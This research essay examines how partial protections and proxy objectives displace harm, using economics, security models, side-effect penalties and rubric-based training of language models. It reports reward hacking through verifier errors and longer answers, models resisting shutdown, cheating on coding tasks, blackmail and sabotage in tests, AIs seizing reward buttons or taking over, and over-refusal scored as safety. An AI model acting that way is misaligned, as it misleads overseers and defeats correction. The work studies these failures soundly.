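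An agent that can settle for less might take fewer than 10 units from B. But each unit from B does five times as much harm as one from A, so protecting A still increases total harm if the displacement share is above 20%.

### Targets that are too secure

Security planners face a similar problem. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides protection among several targets and an attacker who sees the result and then attacks one of them. The attacker chooses the target with the highest aᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that an attack on target i succeeds and aᵢ is what success is worth to the attacker. The defender knows only how likely each possible value of aᵢ is. These values need not match the defender's losses, so the attacker, like an optimizer with an incomplete objective, may not be trying to maximize damage.

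Suppose a successful attack causes a loss of 1 in a small town and 10 in a city, and attacks on the city succeed half the time. Let p be the probability that an attack on the town would succeed, and let the chance that the attacker chooses the town be p/(p + 0.5). If p is 0.5, the defender's expected loss is 2.75. Reducing p to 0.1 increases the expected loss to 4.2, because the attacker chooses the city five times out of six. Leaving the town undefended, so that p is 1, reduces the expected loss to 2.3.

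Bier points out that a target can be "too secure", and that the defender may do better to throw resources away than to add them to a well-protected target. Bier criticizes a formula that guaranteed every American state 0.75% of certain counterterrorism grants, regardless of risk. Bier also finds that one central defender does better than separate owners, because an owner who protects one target makes attacks on the others more likely.

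### The theory of second best

Such reversals are the subject of a theorem in economics, the general theory of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, reviews the debate that followed. The best possible outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse, and the best outcome still available will generally violate them too. In the cheapest-source example, the best outcome requires protecting all three attributes, but if designers cannot protect B, they should leave A unprotected as well.

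Lipsey's illustration is a small country that produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. It has a tariff on Z that it cannot change, and it must choose a tariff on Y. With no tariff on Z, the best tariff on Y would be zero. With one, the answer depends on how people use the goods:

- If Y can replace both X and Z, the best tariff on Y is above zero but below the tariff on Z. Making Y cheaper draws buyers away from X, which they buy too much of, but also from Z, which they already buy too little of.
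- If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidize Y, because cheaper Y encourages them to buy more Z.
- If people use Y together with X, the tariff on Y should be even higher than the one on Z.

David Wiens's *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) extends the theorem beyond economics. Schwarz's *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* summarizes it for any list of valued features that trade off against one another. There are best rates at which to exchange one feature for another. If one of these rates is unattainable, the best rates for all the others change too, unless both the value function and the constraint are separable, meaning roughly that each feature contributes to them independently of the rest.

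The content recommender meets that exception because its utility and its budget are both sums of separate terms. If well-being is stuck at zero, the best levels of the other three attributes rise but remain equal. Proxy weights on revenue, engagement and diversity that are correct for all four attributes are therefore also correct when well-being is missing.

### Rules for partial reform

Trade economists have looked for partial reforms that reliably help. Raimondos-Møller and Woodland (2006), in *Steepest Ascent Tariff Reforms*, describe two established results for a small open economy. Cutting all tariffs by the same proportion raises welfare under a weak condition on how demand responds to income. Cutting only the highest tariff, known as the concertina rule, raises welfare if the taxed good is a net substitute for every other good.

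Anderson and Neary (2004), in *Welfare vs. Market Access*, show that a small change in tariffs affects welfare only through the tariffs' average and variance, both weighted by how readily buyers switch between goods. Suppose tariffs of x and y on two imports that partly replace each other cause a welfare loss of x² + y² − xy. If the tariffs start at 4 and 1, the loss is 13. Abolishing the smaller tariff increases the loss to 16, because it makes the tariffs more unequal. Cutting the larger one from 4 to 3 instead reduces the loss to 7, and halving both reduces it to 3.25.

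The concertina rule can fail when people use the good with the highest tariff together with untaxed goods. For example, the loss from tariffs x and y might be x² + 4y² − 3xy. When x is 6 and y is 5, the loss is 46, and cutting x to 5 raises it to 50. Halving both original tariffs still reduces the loss to a quarter, or 11.5.

We can apply these rules to protection by treating the harm the agent ignores as a tariff. That harm is 1 per unit for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. Starting with the largest means protecting B, then C, then A, which is one of the two safe orders in the table. Starting with the largest harm is also safe for any other costs and losses, as long as the agent meets a fixed need from the cheapest source, because protecting the most harmful remaining attribute either moves the agent to a less harmful one or changes nothing.

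A proportional reform would penalize the agent by the same fraction of the harm on every attribute. The penalty is largest for the most harmful sources, so it never makes the agent switch to a more harmful one. If A and B swapped their losses, a penalty of just over a quarter of the harm would move the agent from A to B, reducing harm from 50 to 10. But designers can penalize harm only to attributes they know about.

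Complete protection can also do more harm than partial protection. In the first tariff example, tariffs of 3 on both imports cause a loss of 9. Halving one tariff reduces the loss to 6.75, but abolishing it leaves the loss at 9. Similarly, in the earlier model, penalizing the use of some of the identical attributes reduced total harm, but forbidding the agent to use them increased it.

Raimondos-Møller and Woodland also look for the small reform with the largest immediate gain. They prove that if every tariff can change, this reform always raises at least one tariff and lowers at least one other. So the best next step may be to undo an earlier one. If designers have protected only A and the agent is using B, removing A's protection cuts harm from 50 to 10.

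Lipsey doubts that any general rule for partial reform is useful in practice. Most proposed rules cover only one kind of distortion, such as taxes, and nearly all depend on restrictive assumptions about which goods substitute for one another. They also ignore effects on innovation. Designers of an optimizer face a similar difficulty, since they rarely know which attributes it would substitute for which.

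However, one of Lipsey's counterexamples fails at the tariff rates he uses. He disputes the rule that two small distortions are better than one large one, using an economy in which people spend equally on X, Y and Z. He claims that 50% tariffs on both imports leave people worse off than a 100% tariff on one and none on the other. But under his own utility formula, the two equal tariffs cause a loss of 1.9% and the single one a loss of 4.8%. Two equal tariffs are worse than a single tariff at twice the rate only when each exceeds about 800%.

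### Choosing attributes by their sensitivity

In the budget model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use sensitivity to decide which attributes the proxy should contain. Their Theorem 3 concerns the efficient agent, which wastes none of the budget it frees. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and values them as people do, any increase in the proxy score also increases true utility, as long as the agent stays close enough to the starting state. This is because each unit of budget moves to an attribute where it adds more utility. As in the cheapest-source example, the designers leave unprotected the attributes where losses matter least.

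With the recommender's earlier starting levels of 2, 3, 6 and 7, the sensitivities of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being are about 0.25, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.07. A proxy with room for two attributes should therefore start with revenue and engagement. Moving one unit of budget from well-being to revenue raises revenue by 0.24 and lowers well-being by 0.07. Designers who chose diversity and well-being instead, perhaps because those seem more important, would lose utility immediately, because moving a unit from revenue to well-being lowers revenue by 0.27 and raises well-being by 0.07.

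The guarantee is only local because sensitivities change as the agent works. Revenue becomes less sensitive as it rises, while well-being becomes more sensitive as it falls. If nobody intervenes, the agent still drives both omitted attributes to zero. Under Proposition 4, the designers avoid this by choosing the most sensitive attributes again at regular intervals. Utility then rises in every interval, provided the agent changes the world slowly enough between updates and does not interfere with them.

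The efficiency assumption is essential because a wasteful agent might do serious damage before anyone can react. Proposition 3 shows that the best guarantee against such an agent is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

Even with an efficient agent, the improvement may not reach the best state. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, for a utility of 19.2. The designers want the agent to take from well-being. But a proxy that can include only two attributes must omit at least one of the three at level 4, and the agent may take from that one instead.

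Proposition 5 solves this problem by also holding attributes fixed. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent may not change the others. The table shows this method applied to the recommender, with the agent finishing each step before the designers choose again.

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
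|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Revenue, well-being | 5.2 | 3 | 6 | 5.2 | 19.49 |
| Engagement, diversity | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 19.97 |
| Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 19.99 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Every step increases utility, because the agent can trade only between the two attributes in its proxy and values them as people do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure leads to a state with the highest possible utility if utility is concave and the budget function is convex. Roughly, these conditions mean that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the one before and uses at least as much of the budget.

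### Measuring what the proxy was supposed to replace

Neth objects that this procedure requires the measurements that proxies are meant to avoid. The proxy never contains more than two attributes at a time, but in the recommender it has included all four after two steps, so the designers must be able to measure each of them. They must also know every attribute's sensitivity in each new state, which requires measuring true utility. Holding the remaining attributes fixed is also hard if nobody can measure them.

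This objection is decisive when nobody can measure an attribute, and weaker when measuring it is possible but expensive. A company that could not track its users' well-being every day might still survey them before each update, and it would only need to rank the attributes by sensitivity. But if it misjudged which attribute is most sensitive, it could put budget into protecting the wrong one.

Neth's objection that compactness excludes bounded utility also applies to this result, but it seems less serious here. Switching to the bounded utility function in Neth's happiness example multiplies both sensitivities in a given state by the same number. Their order stays the same, so the designers would choose the same attributes and the agent would make the same trades.

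As an alternative, Neth proposes "chill optimization". Designers give the agent the best proxy they can build and watch whether things are getting better or worse overall. If things get worse, they stop the agent, try to build a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its level or the sensitivity of each attribute. However, this method doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, or even improving on the starting one, since utility may fall immediately.

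Even the direction of the agent's effect can be hard to judge, because harm may appear only after a delay, or something unrelated to the agent, such as a natural disaster, may cause a decline. The agent must also let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play, and argues that ensuring that people can switch them off is still probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

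Designers could apply the same rule to protection, keeping each new protection only if total harm doesn't rise. In the cheapest-source example, they might protect A, see harm jump from 10 to 50, and remove the protection. If they then protected B and C, harm would stay at 10, and protecting A again would bring it to zero. But if they concluded from the first jump that protection backfires, they would stop with harm at 10.

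## When protecting one attribute also protects others

In the earlier models, each unit an agent takes comes from a single attribute, so a rule protecting that attribute doesn't protect the others. Real actions usually harm several attributes at once. Draining a marsh to build a road harms the birds, the fish and the nearby town's flood defenses, and a law that protects only the birds may save all three by preventing the drainage. This spillover is the main reason protection may fail to concentrate damage on the unprotected attributes.

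### Actions that harm several attributes

Suppose an agent must choose one of four actions. Protecting an attribute forbids every action that harms it, and the agent picks the permitted action with the highest payoff. Value is additive, and the baseline for harm is the state before the agent acts.

| Action | Payoff to the agent | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Loss on D | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
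| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no protection, the agent chooses action 1. Protecting B rules out actions 1 and 2, which also protects A and C, although no rule mentions them. The agent then chooses action 3, which takes 4 from D, so spillover and displacement happen together. Total harm falls from 6 to 4, but it would have risen if action 3 had taken more than 6 from D.

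Protecting A first works less well. The agent switches to action 2, which damages C instead of A and leaves total harm at 6. The designers would then have to protect C and D as well before the agent chose the harmless action. Protecting B and D gives the same result with only two rules. When actions harm several attributes, it can be better to start by protecting one that many actions damage, even if people value another more.

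Effort on one attribute can also improve others that an agent neglects. Wang and Huang model an agent that divides its effort between scored and unscored qualities. They note that the same reasoning effort may improve both accuracy and coherence, in which case coherence benefits even if designers score only accuracy. They argue that this overlap weakens the distortion but does not remove it, as long as some unscored qualities are not perfectly correlated with any scored one.

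For example, suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between accuracy and coherence, and each quality is the square root of the effort it receives. The agent gives accuracy four times as much weight as coherence, but people value the two equally. If effort on one quality doesn't help the other, coherence receives 0.6 units instead of the ideal 5, and total value is 14% below the best possible. Now suppose that half of any effort spent on one quality also counts toward the other. The agent stops working on coherence directly, but coherence still receives the equivalent of 5 units instead of the ideal 7.5, and total value is only 1.4% below the best possible.

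### How many harmful actions survive

A simple probability model shows how spillover grows with the number of protections. Suppose each of many possible actions harms any given attribute with probability q, independently of the others. An action survives m protections only if it harms none of the m protected attributes, so the fraction that survives is

(1 − q)ᵐ.

If q is 0.1, 12% of actions survive 20 protections. If q is 0.3, only 3% survive 10.

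But an agent that considers enough actions can still find many that get past every protection. If q is 0.3 and designers protect 40 attributes, fewer than one action in a million gets past them all. An agent that considers a thousand actions will almost certainly find none, while one that considers ten million will find about six. Designers need six or seven more protections to offset each tenfold increase in the number of actions considered, or about 22 if q is 0.1.

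The agent may not lose much reward either. If an action's reward is unrelated to which attributes it harms, and 12% of actions remain, the best remaining action is on average about the eighth-best overall. In a domain with many similar options, that may be almost as good as the best. The agent will still choose a harmless action if it has a higher reward than the harmful ones.

Actions that survive the rules can harm only unprotected attributes. Suppose there are 100 attributes and each action has a 10% chance of harming each one (q = 0.1). The average action harms ten attributes, and if 20 are protected, the average surviving action harms eight, all among the other 80. Under the independence assumption, a surviving action is still 10% likely to harm each of those 80, so they benefit only if the agent runs out of harmful actions worth taking.

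When harms are correlated, protecting some attributes can also protect others. Suppose half the actions are broad and harm each attribute with probability 0.18, while the other half are narrow and do so with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.1, but 34% of actions now harm none of 20 protected attributes. Nearly all of these are narrow, so the chance that one of them harms any given unprotected attribute is 2.4% instead of 10%. In the four-action example, however, harms to B and D are negatively correlated. The only harmful action that leaves B intact damages D, so protecting B exposes D to damage.

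The choice of attributes also matters. Suppose attributes come in groups of four, and each action has a 0.1 probability of harming any given group, independently of the others. An action that harms a group harms all four of its members. If designers protect every attribute in five groups, their 20 rules have the same effect as five rules, one per group, and 59% of actions remain allowed. If they instead protect one attribute in each of 20 groups, only 12% of actions remain allowed, and each rule also protects the other three attributes in its group.

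### Protecting things that few people value

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose using spillover deliberately. They would describe the world with millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The more that turning on the AI changed the probability of any combination of readings, the more reward it would lose. Few people care how fast Io rotates, but a plan to take over the world would probably disturb at least some of the measurements. Because the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once, Armstrong and Levinstein expect each added variable to make a harmful loophole much harder to find.

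They concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the measurements to whatever values it wanted. This means that q in the probability model depends on the agent, because a capable agent can design an action that damages something people value and resets every measurement that would reveal the damage. The penalty therefore has to stop the AI before it takes control. The penalty may also stop useful work, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect later policy and research.

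In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested a related idea with a single protection. They trained agents in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agents earned reward for tasks such as building gray patterns or removing red ones, and lost none for disturbing green cells. The researchers penalized each agent for changing its ability to achieve one other goal. They generated this goal automatically from random exploration, without indicating that green cells mattered.

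In one task, the penalty reduced damage to green cells by 61% compared with an agent trained only on the reward, and the agent earned 11% more reward. In a second task, damage fell by only a quarter. In a third, it fell by 37%, but the agent also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve one goal tends to preserve its ability to achieve others. They measured side effects only on green cells, so some damage could have moved elsewhere without showing up in the results.

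### Learning a general rule from patches

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that spillover could come from how an agent interprets its rules, as well as from which attributes an action harms. Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. The programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after they forbid that too. Like Arbital's happiness-maximizing AI, the robot treats each patch as a separate restriction. Armstrong suggests it should instead treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common.

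The hope is that an AI given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings might infer that it also should not imprison small children. Armstrong leaves open whether people could supply enough examples, and whether the AI would learn the intended lesson or learn to manipulate the people supplying them.

A companion post, *Emergency learning*, compares the search for unblocked strategies to overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples too narrowly. This comparison suggests that the examples must also be varied, since a system that has seen only black cats may not recognize a white one. People can imagine only some of the ways an AI might misbehave, so their examples probably cover a small part of the possibilities. The post suggests that the learning process account for this limitation and for known warning signs, such as an AI using different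 approaches for different human supervisors.

A disastrous rule can fit even varied examples. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that learns what "low impact" means only from situations where a second AI is switched off. The rule "nothing happens if the second AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits every example. The rule looks artificial to people, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude all rules of this kind.

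### Replies to Armstrong

One commenter was more optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and a rule against breaking vases is simpler than a rule against breaking only vases of the colors mentioned so far. Someone replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be to get the button pressed, which would encourage the AI to seize the button.

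Another commenter called the vase example unrealistic. A child whose grandfather scolds them for breaking a white vase does not conclude that they may break other vases, the commenter argued, so a human-level AI should not either. The response was that the patches were only illustrations. The child also already shares many of the grandfather's concerns, whereas an AI may have to learn them from the patches.

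A third commenter offered a real case of patching. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame and found a powerful tactic in which damaged warships swapped places with ships in the rear. The organizers changed the rules to weaken the tactic. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed, including one that made it worthwhile for a damaged ship to sink itself rather than slow the fleet. Eurisko was not rewarded for finding the purpose behind the new rules, so the case shows the problem but does not test Armstrong's solution.

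Armstrong later commented that the post was old and no longer really reflected his views, but he did not explain which parts he had abandoned. He continued to work on the underlying problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes an AI that earns reward for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. The reward could depend on the smile or on the word. Once the AI discovers that one can appear without the other, it should generate both interpretations as candidates. Armstrong acknowledges that this fails when there are too many candidates and a wrong choice would be too harmful. He thinks the difficulty of extending human values in this way is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

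### What language models learn from examples

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined an unethical way of achieving its goal. On tests similar to these examples, which gave the model opportunities for blackmail or sabotage, its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the examples also discussed ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on *their* ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on those tests and better on a broader assessment. Examples of good behavior therefore taught a more general lesson when they included reasons.

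Models trained on the same examples can also generalize differently. Anthropic gave two models documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, in one case as a matter of affordability and in the other as support for America. It then trained both models identically on the preferences themselves, and each generalized toward the value in its own documents.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far good behavior spreads from a single domain. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations about health in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model scored higher than one given only the usual training on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. It scored significantly worse on one evaluation.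 Harm can spread in the same way, since training a different model to give bad medical advice also lowered its scores on tests unrelated to medicine.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.11, which is small but more than chance would explain. This suggests that good performance on one test is weak evidence of good performance on another. The comparison covers whole models rather than individual actions, so it does not directly test the independence assumption in the probability model.

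Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found more limited spillover in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to write replies as a clinical counselor, using a reward model that encouraged some bad habits. A second language model looked for these habits during training and wrote penalties for them. The penalties improved the quality of the counseling, but more and more replies began with "Okay" until a penalty explicitly covered that habit. The researchers also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs of replies that illustrated the known habits. Quality still rose and then fell during training, and most of the habits that appeared were different from the known ones.

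Even a general lesson may not last if later training rewards ignoring it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models whose earlier training aimed to give them a good character, in some cases by explaining the values behind it. They still cheated on coding tasks once further training rewarded cheating.

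## Scoring language models on many criteria at once

The closest current practice to protecting more attributes is adding criteria to a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response to a prompt. During training, a language model writes responses, a second model (the verifier) checks them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe rubric-like criteria, though often in little detail.

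*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward by adding up the weights of the criteria a response meets and dividing by the total weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to advising the patient to see a doctor and 2 to making no false statements. A response that meets the first two criteria but includes a false statement scores 0.8. If designers add a fourth criterion with a weight of 10, naming the drug is worth 0.25 instead of 0.5. Each new criterion reduces the existing ones' share of the reward, as in the earlier example where designers divided a fixed total weight among the scored qualities.

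A longer rubric does not always protect more attributes. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed have about 26 criteria per prompt, but most of these criteria require a particular piece of content, so together they mainly protect completeness.

### A long rubric with little on what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini, which made many mistakes, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the responses against the rubric and also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without it.

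Some of the gain in score came from the verifier's mistakes. At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

But a better verifier does not help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when judging with the rubric, and the original model on 78% when judging without it. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric. The last two columns cover prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, which the researchers did not use in training.

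| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The trained model scored higher than the original on HealthBench's own rubrics, 0.31 against 0.21, but the judges who worked without a rubric rated it slightly worse overall.

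Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric can list the facts that should appear but not every way an answer can mislead. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first group of criteria to 42.5%, while the share they met of the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but their safety rating did not improve on the same prompts.

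Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. In the budget model's terms, training made the responses more complete by taking more of the reader's time, which the rubric barely protected.

The number of incorrect claims may have increased without a larger share of claims being wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the correlation with the *proportion* of incorrect claims was about zero. The judges' instructions tied the factual rating to the number of errors, so a longer answer could get a lower rating with the same error rate. Counting errors is still reasonable, because a patient might act on any one of them.

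Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence linking the imbalance to the decline is correlational, because they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. As next steps, they suggest changing the weights, adding criteria against particular faults, or updating the rubric during training. Their comparison of verifiers is closer to an experiment, because those runs differed only in the verifier. Using the better verifier reduced the drop in overall quality from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. However, they ran each configuration only once, and all the judges were language models.

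### Better judging of fixed answers

A longer rubric may still make a better judge. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests this with pairs of images in which people had already chosen the better one. For each pair in a small set, a model writes K candidate rubrics that explain the choice. A check discards any candidate that fails to reproduce that choice, and a model then merges the rest into one rubric. The table shows how often a judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, agreed with people on other pairs.

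| Candidate rubrics per pair (K) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.2% |
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

The paper concludes that additional criteria capture aspects of quality that a smaller set misses. But K is the number of candidate criteria before merging, so the final rubric for K = 20 doesn't necessarily have four times as many criteria as the one for K = 5.

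Rubrics do not always improve judging. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on a judging benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. It also reports that rubrics can improve accuracy on ordinary examples while reducing it on adversarial ones. The second result is more worrying for training, because an optimizer searches for responses that score well, whether or not they are good.

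Even a reliable gain on fixed answers would not establish what happens under optimization. A judge can ignore a quality and still compare answers well if the answers in the test hardly differ in that quality. For example, a judge using a rubric that omits length will do quite well on pairs of similar length. But if training nearly triples the length of responses, as it did in the medical run, the omission matters much more.

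Training can also make a judge's mistakes more common. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria for the original Qwen model's medical responses, but the panel unanimously rejected most of the credit that GPT-4o-mini newly awarded late in training. Responses that wrongly earn credit may be rare at first, but training makes them more likely because they earn credit.

Some evidence suggests that better judging carries over to the trained model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also used its rubrics to train an image generator, with three different judges. The more accurate the judge, the more the generator improved on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects and attributes. Its score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with the weakest judge and to 0.80 with the strongest. But these runs varied the judge and kept K at 5, so they provide little evidence about longer rubrics.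 GenEval also mostly checks for content that should be present, and the medical model improved on that kind of check too.

### When a scored quality gets worse

In the medical run, criteria that forbid specific content, such as invented eligibility rules, had 5% of the weight. The share of these criteria that responses met fell from 59.4% to 53%. Shan and Shao call this kind of trade-off "criterion bleeding". Their example is a model that scores well on safety by refusing valid requests, which makes it less helpful.

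Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied such losses in a simpler setting. They trained three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems and rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules scored each response 0 or 1 on each objective. They tested eight methods for combining the three rewards, seven established and one new method of their own.

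Which objectives scored poorly depended on both the method and the model. With a fixed weighted sum, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B quickly became more concise and clear but less accurate. GradNorm, which adjusts weights to balance the pace of learning, had the same effect on the version without instruction training. A Lagrangian method, which treats accuracy as the main goal and conciseness and clarity as constraints, kept that version accurate but did much worse on the other two. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved on all three objectives under the same training procedures.

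Lu and Jiang explain the losses with what they call a covariance law. Let s be the combined score and r the reward for one objective. After a small training step of size η,

change in the average of r ≈ η × Cov(r, s),

where the covariance is taken over the model's current responses to the same prompt. An objective improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to do well on that objective, and gets worse if they tend to do badly on it. The law describes only a small step. As the model changes, so do the covariances, and an objective that improves early in training may decline later.

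Their explanation does not fully explain why accuracy fell in these runs, because the covariance law describes steps that directly adjust the probabilities of whole responses rather than the model's parameters. They found that the gradients of the three objectives, the directions of parameter change that raise each objective fastest, rarely conflicted. If the gradients never conflicted, a small enough step along a weighted sum of them could not make any objective worse.

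Lu and Jiang's own method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, increases the weight of any objective whose covariance with the training signal falls below a target. It gave the most balanced results across the three models, although the Lagrangian method was slightly more accurate on both versions of Qwen2.5. When they applied their method to Qwen3, the weight on accuracy grew far more than the other two.

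This remedy works only for qualities that somebody scores. Lu and Jiang measured nothing outside the three objectives, but the proof of their law does not require r to be part of s, so we can also apply it to an unscored quality u. If s is a weighted sum of rewards rⱼ with weights λⱼ, then

change in the average of u ≈ η × Σ λⱼ Cov(u, rⱼ).

For a scored quality, this sum includes the quality's own weight times its variance, which is never negative and helps the quality improve. An unscored quality has no such term, so whether it improves depends entirely on how it varies with the scored qualities.

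Suppose half of a model's responses are concise, half mention a drug's side effects, and 15% do both. If the two were independent, 25% would do both, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. Rewarding responses for mentioning side effects will therefore make them less concise, at least at first. Now suppose designers add a criterion against irrelevant material. Half the responses meet it, and 40% both meet it and are concise, so its covariance with conciseness is 0.15. If the two criteria have equal weight, the covariances sum to 0.05 and conciseness improves, even though neither criterion mentions it. If criteria like the one on side effects have ten times the weight of those like the one on irrelevant material, roughly the balance in the medical rubrics, conciseness declines again.

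Adding a criterion can harm or help an unscored quality. Chen and colleagues argue that each additional criterion gives criteria more ways to interfere with one another. Three criteria form 3 pairs and 26 form 325, but some of those pairs may covary positively.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments trains the same model on different numbers of criteria and measures every quality left unscored. Wang and Huang propose a test that adds tools, but this would also change the task, so quality might fall for reasons unrelated to scoring. They also suggest varying the number of scored qualities, which would better isolate the effect of scoring.

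Researchers could choose ten qualities that they can measure separately, then train copies of one model with one, two, five, nine or all ten qualities scored. Each quality should have the same number of criteria, since 26 criteria about completeness protect only one attribute. Which qualities are scored matters as well as how many, so each number below ten needs several randomly chosen sets. Five sets for each of those four numbers, with three runs per set, plus three runs with all ten scored, make 63 training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half per run, so at that scale the test would take about 36,000 GPU-hours. Models as small as Lu and Jiang's would need much less GPU time.

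In the earlier ten-quality example, adding a score affected the unscored qualities differently depending on whether the total weight of the scores grew or stayed fixed. With GRPO, the training method in the medical and science runs, researchers could not compare these two cases just by changing the weights. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of responses, so doubling every weight has no effect. Researchers could instead vary the reward's relative strength by changing the penalty that training applies when a model departs from its original behavior.

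Training may change a model regardless of what the reward measures, so the untrained model is not a sufficient baseline. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which even spurious rewards produced substantial gains. Training a few models on random scores would help separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of training itself.

The judges who measure the ten qualities should be different from the verifier and should not see the rubric. If a program could check the criteria for the scored qualities, the researchers would not confuse the verifier's mistakes with displacement. They should also compare runs at several points in training, since a model may take longer to learn more criteria.

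The results should include the change in each unscored quality, the worst single loss, and the change in total value, calculated with weights that people chose beforehand. An average over the unscored qualities could hide a severe loss on one of them. Total value at each size would show whether scoring only a few qualities produces the dip that the ten-quality example predicts.

Researchers could make the test more informative by using the covariance law to predict, before training, which unscored qualities will decline. They would calculate how each quality varies with the planned score across the original model's responses, then check how long the predictions hold as training continues.

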